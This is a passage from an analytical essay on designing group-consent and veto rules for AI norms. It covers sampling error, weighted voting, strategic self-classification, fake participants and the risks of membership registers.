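Conveners usually estimate a group's support from a sample, and the lowest of many estimates is likely to be too low. Suppose 75% of the people in each of 20 groups support a norm, which needs two thirds of every group to pass. The convener samples 50 people from each group, so the norm needs at least 34 of them. The number in favour, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that a given group falls short is

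P(X ≤ 33) = Σ C(50, x) × 0.75ˣ × 0.25⁵⁰⁻ˣ = 9.8%, summing over x from 0 to 33.

If the 20 samples are independent, the chance that at least one falls below two thirds is 1 − 0.902²⁰, or 87%. The rule would therefore probably block a norm that three quarters of every group supports. If the same 1,000 answers were pooled, measured support would almost never fall below two thirds.

| People sampled in each group | Total sample | Chance that a given group fails | Chance that at least one of 20 fails |
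|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 9.8% | 87% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2.8% | 43% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 8% |

A convener who can't afford larger samples could let a group block a norm only when its result is clearly below two thirds. In a sample of 50 people, that might mean 27 or fewer in favour. The chance that at least one of the 20 groups casts a false veto then drops to 2%. But a group whose members are evenly divided would lose its veto about 24% of the time, so this remedy protects popular norms partly by overriding real objections.

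### The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues

Konya and colleagues dealt with this risk in their dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which ran from April to July 2024. The peacebuilders took part through the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a civil society network. The organisers recognised three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not fully identify with either of the others. Each side held its own dialogue before about 120 people joined a shared one.

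To find promising statements, the team calculated max-min agreement across demographic groups, using software to predict missing votes as in Konya's first trial. Such predictions are risky when groups are small. If 42 people are split by age and sex into six groups of seven, for example, one wrong prediction changes a group's support by 14 percentage points. To guard against such errors, Konya and colleagues also accepted statements that did well under the Community Notes model.

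For the final vote, the team dropped the predictions and the small groups. Participants voted on all the statements, and for each one the team reported the support from whichever of the three sides backed it least. That figure was at least 90% for each of five demands to world leaders, including 92% for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Among five messages to residents of the region, a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest figure, 84%.

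The study sensibly used many groups to look for agreement and only a few to confirm it. But the results are weak evidence that three groups with vetoes would usually agree, because the participants had chosen to work for peace and the team published only selected results. Konya and colleagues also warn that people agree more easily on bland statements than on concrete ones. A convener who keeps adding groups may end up with norms that everyone accepts because they hardly constrain the model.

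### If every minority deserves a veto

However many groups there are, a minority within one can ask for the same protection. For example, Belgium's German speakers, whose representatives sit in the French language group, could make the same complaint about French speakers that French speakers make about the Dutch-speaking majority.

The economist Murray Rothbard used this argument against Calhoun in *Anatomy of the State*. If states deserve a veto, he asked, why not counties, cities and wards? People also have interests as bakers or taxi drivers, and he asked why those groups shouldn't have a veto too. He concluded that a consistent theory of concurrence would give every individual a veto. Rothbard, an anarchist, welcomed this conclusion and its implication that a person could secede from the state. Someone who wants shared rules will more likely see it as a reason to doubt the premise.

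The argument succeeds if the only reason for a veto is that a majority might exploit a minority, since this can happen in any group whose members disagree. Calhoun had a narrower reason, which was to protect people whom a decision would affect unequally. A norm on medical advice affects bakers much as it affects everyone else, so on his view they would need no veto over it. This limit stops the regress at groups with a distinct stake. Someone still has to identify those groups, though, and a subgroup can have a stake of its own, as religious women do in a norm about headscarves.

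For some AI norms, it is practical to let individuals opt out. If a model lets users choose its tone, people who dislike the default can change it without anyone's consent, and no group needs a veto. Opting out doesn't work for a norm on helping to build weapons, because the people at risk aren't the ones choosing the settings.

### Weighing imposed costs against decision costs

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, give a reason to stop short of unanimity. The two economists imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. The more people who must agree, the less often others can impose a harmful decision on that person, and under unanimity they never can. But reaching agreement takes time and effort, and the cost rises steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two:

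total cost = imposed cost + decision cost.

Buchanan and Tullock count individuals, but the same reasoning applies to groups. The table uses invented costs for a convener with 20 groups. Each group that the rule lets the others overrule adds 5 to the imposed cost for an ordinary norm, and 100 for one that could do serious harm.

| Groups that must agree | Imposed cost, ordinary norm | Decision cost | Total, ordinary norm | Total, serious norm |
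|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 905 |
| 14 | 30 | 8 | 38 | 608 |
| 17 | 15 | 14 | 29 | 314 |
| 19 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 130 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Of these rules, requiring consent from 17 groups has the lowest cost for the ordinary norm, and requiring it from all 20 has the lowest cost for the serious one. A bare majority has no special status in this theory.

Decision costs rise near unanimity because of hold-outs. If 11 of 20 groups must agree, supporters can replace a group that demands too much. If all 20 must agree, no group can be replaced, so each can try to claim most of the benefit in return for its consent. Calhoun expected necessity to make groups compromise. In *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm*, Salter notes that this expectation seems to assume that people can't credibly threaten to reject a deal when doing so would hurt them too.

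The history of Poland-Lithuania supports Buchanan and Tullock. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles and foreign powers paid deputies to do this. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one parliament completed its work. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto.

However, a hold-out needs somebody who can make demands, and strata and opinion clusters have no negotiators. For them, the main decision cost is a failed ballot followed by another draft. If every draft had the 12% chance calculated for 20 groups, a convener would need about eight drafts on average. If each draft took as much time and money as Konya's first American trial, eight would take about four months and $80,000. With five groups, the convener would need fewer than two drafts on average. A convener who learns from each failure should need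 fewer drafts than these averages.

Discussion can also reduce the drawbacks of requiring near-unanimity. In the peacebuilders' dialogues, one of the Israeli side's main red lines was any justification of the attack of October 7th, 2023. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this red line, some worried that it would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but analysing its causes would not. A yes-or-no ballot would have recorded the objection but would not have produced this solution.

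Buchanan and Tullock's argument assumes that people don't know which side they will be on, so it is weakest where minorities most need protection. They concede that it has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion if one coalition has a clear advantage. A permanent minority knows that it will bear the imposed costs, so it will want a stricter rule than the majority does. They add that some movement between groups is enough to prevent permanent coalitions. Opinion clusters that change from one subject to the next may allow enough movement, but groups based on race or first language usually don't.

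### Accepting the consent of most groups

The simplest remedy is to require most groups to agree rather than all. If 20 groups each accept a norm with probability 0.9, independently, all 20 accept it 12% of the time, at least 18 accept it 68% of the time, and at least 16 accept it 96% of the time. Requiring only most groups also prevents a few samples that happen to be unrepresentative from blocking a popular norm.

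The drawback is that the other groups can overrule up to four groups, possibly the same four every time. A convener could record which groups are overruled and restore a group's veto after, say, three defeats in a row. Counting groups also gives people a reason to split groups that support a norm so that it passes, as in the plan to turn Washington, D.C., into 127 states.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) uses the median group to compare ways of choosing a few opinions that represent a large online discussion. It measures how many people in each political group approve none of the chosen opinions, and reports the median across groups because one very disadvantaged group can dominate a worst-case measure and force an algorithm to sacrifice overall quality. Using the median is reasonable for a summary, which can include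 several opinions, but it would be too weak as a rule for adopting norms. With 21 groups, a norm could have majority support in the median group while majorities in ten others opposed it.

### Having fewer groups

A minimum group size limits the number of vetoes. If each group in a partition must contain at least 5% of the population, there can be at most 20 groups, and a minimum of 20% allows at most five. In *Prosocial Media*, a proposal for redesigning social media, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) similarly focus on the two to seven main subgroups of each community. They assume that divisions between prominent subgroups do more to prevent shared beliefs than disagreements among small ones. That may be right for news feeds, but a minimum size removes the veto of very small groups, which can have the most to lose from an AI norm.

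If sampling error is the only problem, the convener should set a minimum sample size for each group instead of a minimum group size. Jews make up about 2% of Americans, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include only about 20. A convener who wanted to count them as a group could recruit 200, then give their answers less weight when calculating overall support. This costs more, but it lets a small community keep its veto.

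### Square-root weights

Weighted voting gives each group a number of votes instead of a veto. If votes are proportional to population, large groups dominate, while equal votes give people in small groups far more influence than people in large ones. In 1946, when governments were debating the design of the UN, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise in which each country's voting power would grow with the square root of its population.

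His argument starts with the chance that one person's vote decides how their group votes. If N people vote independently and each is equally likely to say yes or no, this chance is about

√(2 / πN).

When a group becomes four times as large, each member's chance of being decisive falls by half, not by three quarters. The larger group therefore needs twice the voting power of the smaller one, rather than four times, to give everyone equal influence on the final result.

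The convener must also set a quota, the share of all votes that a norm needs. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, looked for the quota at which each group's actual power best matches its number of votes. For M groups, it is approximately

½ + 1/√(πM).

This gives a required share of votes of about 63% for 20 groups, which falls toward 50% as the number of groups grows. Under a concurrence rule, adding groups instead brings the requirement closer to unanimity.

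Under square-root weighting, the groups lose their guaranteed protection. Suppose five groups have 49%, 25%, 16%, 9% and 1% of the population. The weighting gives them 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes. The smallest group has 5% of the votes, five times its share of the population. But if a norm needs 15 of the 20 votes, close to what the formula gives for five groups, only the largest group can block it alone.

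Penrose's argument also depends on people voting independently. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, extend it to choices along a scale, such as the level of a subsidy. They find that square-root weights give people roughly equal influence when their positions are independent, but that weights proportional to population are fairer when members of each group tend to share a position that sets them apart from other groups. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that strong correlations cause deviations from the square-root law, but defend independence as a reasonable assumption when designing a system for the future. Group vetoes make most sense when opinion divides along group lines, which is also when the case for square-root weights is weakest. A convener might still choose square-root weights as a political compromise, but couldn't claim that they give everyone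 equal influence.

Weyl and colleagues describe a different reason for square-root weights, which Gitcoin, a system for funding open-source software, has used. Members of the same group tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional supporter from that group adds less evidence that a project is good. This argument allows for correlation, but it treats votes as evidence about quality, not as consent. When all members of a group oppose a norm that would harm them, they are not simply making a correlated mistake.

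### Taking a geometric mean

A geometric mean corrects the multiplied score for the number of groups. With k groups, it is the kth root of the product, so 75% support in every group gives a score of 0.75 whether there are two groups or twenty. A convener can then keep the same cut-off when the number of groups changes.

But taking the root doesn't change how norms rank for a given set of groups. The norm with 95% support in nine groups and 10% in the tenth has a geometric mean of 0.76, so it still beats the one with 75% in every group. It would pass a cut-off of 0.75 even though 90% of one group doesn't support it. The convener could also require at least 40% support in every group, but this would restore a veto at a lower threshold, and sampling error would matter again.

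### Keeping vetoes for vital matters

Buchanan and Tullock thought a rational person would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away basic rights or property, and a less demanding rule for most others. One of their examples is town planning, where changing the permitted use of one piece of land may require near-consensus among the owners of nearby property.

In AI, this could give gay people a veto over a norm that lets a model guess users' sexual orientation, but not over how often the model uses exclamation marks. It would also reduce the number of vetoes on each norm. If only two of 20 groups are seriously exposed to a norm and each has a 90% chance of accepting it, both accept 81% of the time. Exposed groups may be more likely to refuse, but even if each had only a 60% chance of accepting, both would accept 36% of the time, about three times as often as all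 20 groups would at 90% each.

It is difficult to decide what counts as vital. In 1966, France insisted that when a member's very important interests were at stake, governments in the European Economic Community had to keep negotiating until they agreed unanimously. In practice, each government decided for itself whether its interests qualified, and ministers rarely outvoted one another for well over a decade. In 1982, Britain invoked this understanding to try to block an increase in farm prices while it was seeking a lower contribution to the Community's budget. Enough other members rejected Britain's claim to pass the increase.

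A convener could avoid this by publishing a list of protected subjects before any vote and letting an independent panel settle disputed cases. A group could then veto a norm only after convincing the panel that the norm exposed it to serious harm. This would make hold-outs harder, but a group would have no veto if the panel failed to recognise the danger it faced.

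## Checking membership and strategic self-classification

A veto protects a group only while its real members decide how the group votes. Opponents of a norm can join a group that supports it and make that group refuse, while supporters can join a group that opposes it and outvote the objectors. Self-classification makes both moves very easy, because people only have to declare which group they belong to.

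### How many newcomers it takes

Suppose a group has n members, of whom a share p above one half support a norm. If k opponents join, support falls to pn/(n + k), and the group no longer has a majority in favour once

k ≥ (2p − 1)n.

Conversely, if p is below one half, supporters can lift the group's veto if more than (1 − 2p)n of them join it.

| Members | Opponents needed to block a norm with 70% support | Supporters needed to pass a norm with 30% support |
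|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 9 |
| 100 | 40 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 400,001 |

These numbers depend on the size of the group, not of the whole population, so small groups are the easiest to capture. If a consultation of a million people gives a veto to a community of 100, then 40 newcomers can decide the result for everyone. Raising the threshold makes blocking even easier. If approval requires two thirds of the community, six new opponents are enough to block the norm with 70% support, while it takes 110 new supporters to pass the norm with 30% support.

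The newcomers can already be voters in another group. In the vote on whether a model should alert the police, group C blocked the norm because only 6 of its 20 members supported it, while 40 of group A's 50 members did. If nine of A's supporters declare themselves members of C instead, support in C rises to 15 of 29, and A still has 31 of 41. The norm now passes, although nobody has changed their mind about it and no authority has redrawn a group's boundary.

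Lev and Lewenberg study this kind of movement in *Reverse Gerrymandering* (2019). In their model, the groups are fixed and voters move between them, one at a time, to help their favourite option win more groups. If the groups' sizes can differ by only one person, voters eventually stop moving in most versions of the model. With looser limits, they can keep moving in a cycle. *Gerrymandering* (2019) proves that, when there are few options, a computer can efficiently find the fewest moves that make a chosen option win, so working out whom to move isn't a serious obstacle.

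Both papers concern ordinary elections, but vetoes can also produce a cycle. Suppose 60 supporters and 40 opponents can each choose between two groups, and both groups must approve the norm. If the supporters divide evenly, all 40 opponents can join one group and outvote the 30 supporters there. If 11 supporters then switch to that group, they win it by 41 to 40 and keep the other by 19 to 0. But 19 opponents can then move to the second group and tie the vote, which blocks the norm again. Whichever side moves last wins, so a convener who lets people declare their own membership should stop accepting declarations before publishing the proposals.

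### Letting people declare their own group

Self-declaration has a respectable theoretical defence. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who is a J?"*, imagine that everyone in a society has an opinion about who belongs to some group, and they look for a fair way to combine these opinions. They set five requirements:

- If everyone agrees about a person, that settles the matter.
- Two people whose positions in the set of opinions are the same get the same answer.
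- A member can't lose membership because one more person recognises them.
- A person's membership depends only on opinions about that person and on who else belongs.
- If anyone claims to belong, the group can't be empty, and if anyone claims not to belong, it can't include everyone.

They prove that self-declaration is the only rule that meets all five requirements. Cho and Ju (2017) extend the question to several groups at once, such as the 18 ethnic categories in the 2011 UK census, and again find that a few plausible requirements lead to self-declaration.

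The fifth requirement gives special weight to people's own claims. Without it, a society could also choose to admit only people whom everyone recognises as members. Kasher and Rubinstein say their result is a purely logical exercise and doesn't necessarily support self-declaration. When membership carries a veto, a convener has good reason to reject the fifth requirement, because an outsider may claim to belong just to defeat the real members.

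A campaign can change what people declare even when they have nothing to gain. In the 2001 census, about 390,000 people in England and Wales gave their religion as Jedi after emails encouraged them to. More people said they were Jedi than said they were Sikh or Jewish. The statisticians counted the Jedi as having no religion, but a convener couldn't have set them aside so easily if they had all written "Sikh".

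A 1993 Hungarian law let 13 recognised minorities elect their own local councils, called minority self-governments. To avoid making people register their ethnicity, it allowed every local voter to take part and anyone to stand. Some candidates with no connection to a minority stood for the money or influence, which Hungarians came to call ethno-business. In 2002, non-Roma candidates, including the mayor's wife, won seats on the Roma self-government in the town of Jászladány. The town was then in a dispute over a private school that critics said would segregate Roma children, and the law required a minority self-government's consent to local education decrees that affected its community. Voters from the majority could therefore help choose who held the minority's veto over those decrees.

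A reform in 2005 restricted voting to people who put themselves on a minority's voter register. This stopped the rest of a town from voting by default, but officials still couldn't check whether a declaration was true, and 30 registered voters were enough for an election. In 2011, parliament added a better check by allowing a town to hold a minority election only if enough of its residents had declared that minority in the census. Census totals don't identify anyone, so officials can use them to spot an implausible register without creating another list of names. But the totals don't show who on the register made a false declaration, and people who know how the government will use the census can misreport there too.

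Strategic declarations can also save an agreement. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other, and in November 2001 the election of a First Minister and deputy needed a majority of both unionists and nationalists. David Trimble and Mark Durkan had the support of about 70% of members but lost among unionists by 30 votes to 29. Days later, three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither side, changed their designation to unionist to help the pair, who then won. By the formula above, two would have been enough. The change preserved power-sharing but overrode the veto that most unionists had just used. A 2006 law now lets members change designation during a term only if they also change party.

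### Asking the existing members

Requiring other people to confirm a declaration of membership makes capture harder. *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998) describes a range of rules that differ in one number, s. A person's view of their own membership stands if at least s people share it, including that person. If s is 1, the rule is self-declaration. If s is 10, a newcomer needs nine others to agree. At the highest permitted value, slightly more than half the population, the rule becomes majority rule.

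Newcomers can get around these rules by vouching for each other. If 40 opponents all recognise one another, each has 40 people's agreement, so any s up to 40 lets them in. The rules also require as much agreement for someone who says they don't belong as for someone who says they do, so a high s could keep a person in a religious community they have left.

Samet and Schmeidler show that honesty is the best strategy under all these rules, but only if people care about who belongs for its own sake and their wish to include someone doesn't depend on who else is in the group. Strategic newcomers break this condition. Someone who opposes a norm has no wish to join a group that will reject it anyway, but very much wants to join one that would otherwise approve it by a few votes.

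A convener could instead give the decision only to people who are already members. Keidar, Lewis-Pye and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Consensus for Democratic Governance*, propose such a rule for online communities that may contain fake or duplicate accounts. If up to f of the n members are fake, the share whose approval a newcomer needs to exceed is

(n + f) / 2n.

If a group has 100 members, up to 20 of them fake, a newcomer needs more than 60 votes. Even if all 20 fakes vote in favour, at least 41 of the 80 genuine members, a majority, must agree. But if all 20 fakes refuse, a genuine newcomer needs votes from 61 of the 80. As written, the rule also requires members to have more than 60 votes to stay, so 40 of the 100 could expel someone by withholding their votes.

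The main objection to letting members decide is this power to exclude. The Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children had grown up there, challenged the rule, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she couldn't sue the tribe over it in federal court. The decision protected the tribe from outside control at the expense of some of its women. Under a concurrence rule, a group's leaders could similarly keep a veto by refusing to recognise the members most likely to accept a norm.

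Dividing a whole population by asking people who belongs with whom is even harder. Suppose one person groups Ana, Ben and Carla together, another groups only Ana and Ben, and a third groups only Ben and Carla. Majorities then put Ana with Ben and Ben with Carla, but not Ana with Carla, so the majority view isn't a consistent division into groups. Kasher and Rubinstein cite a theorem that if a rule decides each pair separately and respects unanimous opinions, it must rely on a fixed set of judges, possibly just one person, and put two people in the same group only when all the judges do. So a convener who wants more than self-declaration will usually need some authority, and must justify choosing it.

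### Companies in several national delegations

A check on nationality can miss the interest that matters, even though nations look like the easiest groups to check because passports and official delegations already exist. European standard-setting for AI is an example. A company that follows an approved "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the EU's AI Act that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, write these standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies send delegations and vote on the drafts, though no single delegation has a veto.

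*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that companies can join the national body of every country where they have a branch. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled one company's expert defending a comment by a colleague in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. According to the investigation, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations.

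The basic claim is well supported. France and the United Kingdom are among the few countries whose national committees publish their members, and Corporate Europe Observatory found Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft on both committees. The story about seven countries comes from one unnamed person. The wider count of 143 participants, 55% of them from companies or consultancies, comes mostly from LinkedIn and covers only part of the committee. None of this shows that a company changed a national vote. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed on, and a company is only one member of that committee, although often one of the few with time to draft text.

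Officials did not dispute the practice in their replies. The committee's secretariat didn't answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepts that industry supplies most of the 200-plus participants and calls this a "functional feature" of technical standards. Asked how it prevents a few large companies from capturing the process, the Commission pointed to its funding for other participants and its own review of finished standards. It did not mention companies that take part through several delegations.

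The official records don't make this easy to check either. According to the European Commission, the committee's members can see a list of participants with their contact details and national body, but the public can't. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the responsible department replied that it held no documents showing them. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In its answer, the Commission stressed that seven of its officials observe the committee and that it will assess each standard before giving it legal effect. These checks may catch a bad standard, but they don't reveal who employs the people who wrote it.

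Non-profits also use national delegations in this way. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, notes that representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended the November 2025 plenary as members of national delegations. It would be better to make participants disclose their employers and clients, and to limit how many delegations one organisation can join, than to bar everyone with an international employer. A ban would remove much of the available expertise. If seven delegations agree because one company has persuaded people in each, their agreement is much weaker evidence of consent from seven nations than if they had decided independently.

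### Groups inferred from behaviour

When software infers groups from votes, people can't get into a group by falsely claiming to belong, but they can still vote insincerely to be placed in it. In Polis, they could vote with a cluster on most statements and against it on the one that matters to them. The capture formula then applies to the cluster as it does to any other group.

Researchers have studied this risk most closely for Community Notes, which relies on people's past ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings by 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When these bad raters made up between 5% and 20% of the total, they could suppress nearly all the helpful notes on one side of the main disagreement while barely affecting the other side.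 The 5% figure applies when raters are polarised and choose notes in a biased way. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final result, but once there are enough bad raters, they change that result and so avoid removal.

The simulation doesn't show that anyone has done this on X. It assumes that each person's bias is a single number and that the bad raters always know which notes are helpful. Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish roughly a third or more of the helpful notes. The attack was also noticeable, because the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%.

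It would be harder to say what counts as an attack in a vote on AI norms. Truong and colleagues could identify bad raters because they had decided in advance which notes were helpful, but norms have no correct answers set in advance. If 20% of participants reject a norm that everyone else likes, they may be a coordinated campaign or the minority that the veto is meant to protect, and their votes could look the same in both cases.

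### Fake participants and proof of personhood

Capture becomes even easier when the newcomers can be fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about its rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Those fakes were crude, and AI can produce far better ones. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI respondent he built passed 99.8% of the checks that surveys use to detect inattentive people and bots. An AI agent can also keep up a consistent identity through a long discussion, so it could join a small group whose members expect to talk to one another.

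Polis leaves the defence against fake participants to the convener, who decides whether people must log in. Gelauff excluded two of his 271 conversations because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. These exclusions don't show how common fraud is, because careful fraud would look like ordinary voting.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to ensure that each person has only one account, ideally without revealing who they are. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a special device and issues a credential to each person it hasn't seen before. The computer scientist Bryan Ford has proposed "pseudonym parties", at which people gather in many places at the same time and each receive one anonymous token. Because nobody can attend two at once, the organizers don't need to record names or body measurements. But someone who is ill, in prison or at work that day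 wouldn't get a token and so couldn't vote. Iris scans avoid that problem but require collecting very sensitive data, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting it there.

These schemes would stop one person from posing as 40 newcomers, but 40 real people could still lie to join the same group, because proof that someone is a unique human doesn't show whether they are Kurdish, religious or under 45. People can also sell or lend their credentials. Personhood checks therefore protect large groups well, since few campaigns can recruit 4,000 real people to lie, but they protect a community of 100 much less.

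### Official records and their dangers

A convener could use official records to check which group someone belongs to. These work well for age and citizenship, which most governments already record. But a reliable register of people's ethnicity, religion or opinions would be much more dangerous than a false declaration.

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipal registers recorded residents' religion. The German occupiers used these records, along with a compulsory registration of Jews in 1941, to find people for deportation. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians cite the quality of the Dutch records as one of several reasons for the difference. In Rwanda, identity cards stated each person's ethnicity, and militias at roadblocks used them to pick out Tutsi during the 1994 genocide. Officials in both countries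 had started recording this information years before anyone used it for murder, so a convener's good intentions offer little reassurance about how membership records will later be used.

Records of opinion can be harmful too. In Venezuela, more than three million people signed petitions in 2003 and 2004 for a vote to remove President Hugo Chávez. His supporters widely distributed a database containing their names. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and his colleagues later found that people it identified as opponents earned about 5% less than before and were less likely to have a job. A list of people who voted against a government's preferred AI norm could be used in the same way. Opinion clusters don't remove this danger, because the convener still stores votes, and votes on norms about abortion, blasphemy and sexuality can reveal a great deal about a person.

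EU data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion and political opinion unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A convener can reduce the risk further by asking for a person's group on the ballot and deleting the individual answers after counting. But it then can't investigate a suspicious result or notice that someone has declared a different group each year. Alternatively, voters can use a digital credential to prove membership without revealing their names to the convener, but whoever issues the credential still needs to know who belongs.

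For large groups, random selection is a better safeguard than a register. If the convener invites people by lottery, 40 volunteers from a country of millions have almost no chance of being chosen, whatever they would declare. The convener doesn't need to verify each answer, only to compare the totals with a census. Random selection doesn't help if many people are prepared to lie, and when the group is small, even 1% of outsiders can be enough to distort the result. Suppose a community makes up 2% of the population and only 30% of its members support a norm. If 1% of everyone else falsely claims to belong and votes in favour, a third of the apparent members are outsiders, and measured support rises to 53%.

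A community that small may need an organisation that already knows its members, such as a tribal government, to hold the vote and report only the result. The convener then never sees a list of names, but has to trust the organisation to count honestly and to include members the organisation would rather leave out, such as Julia Martinez's children.
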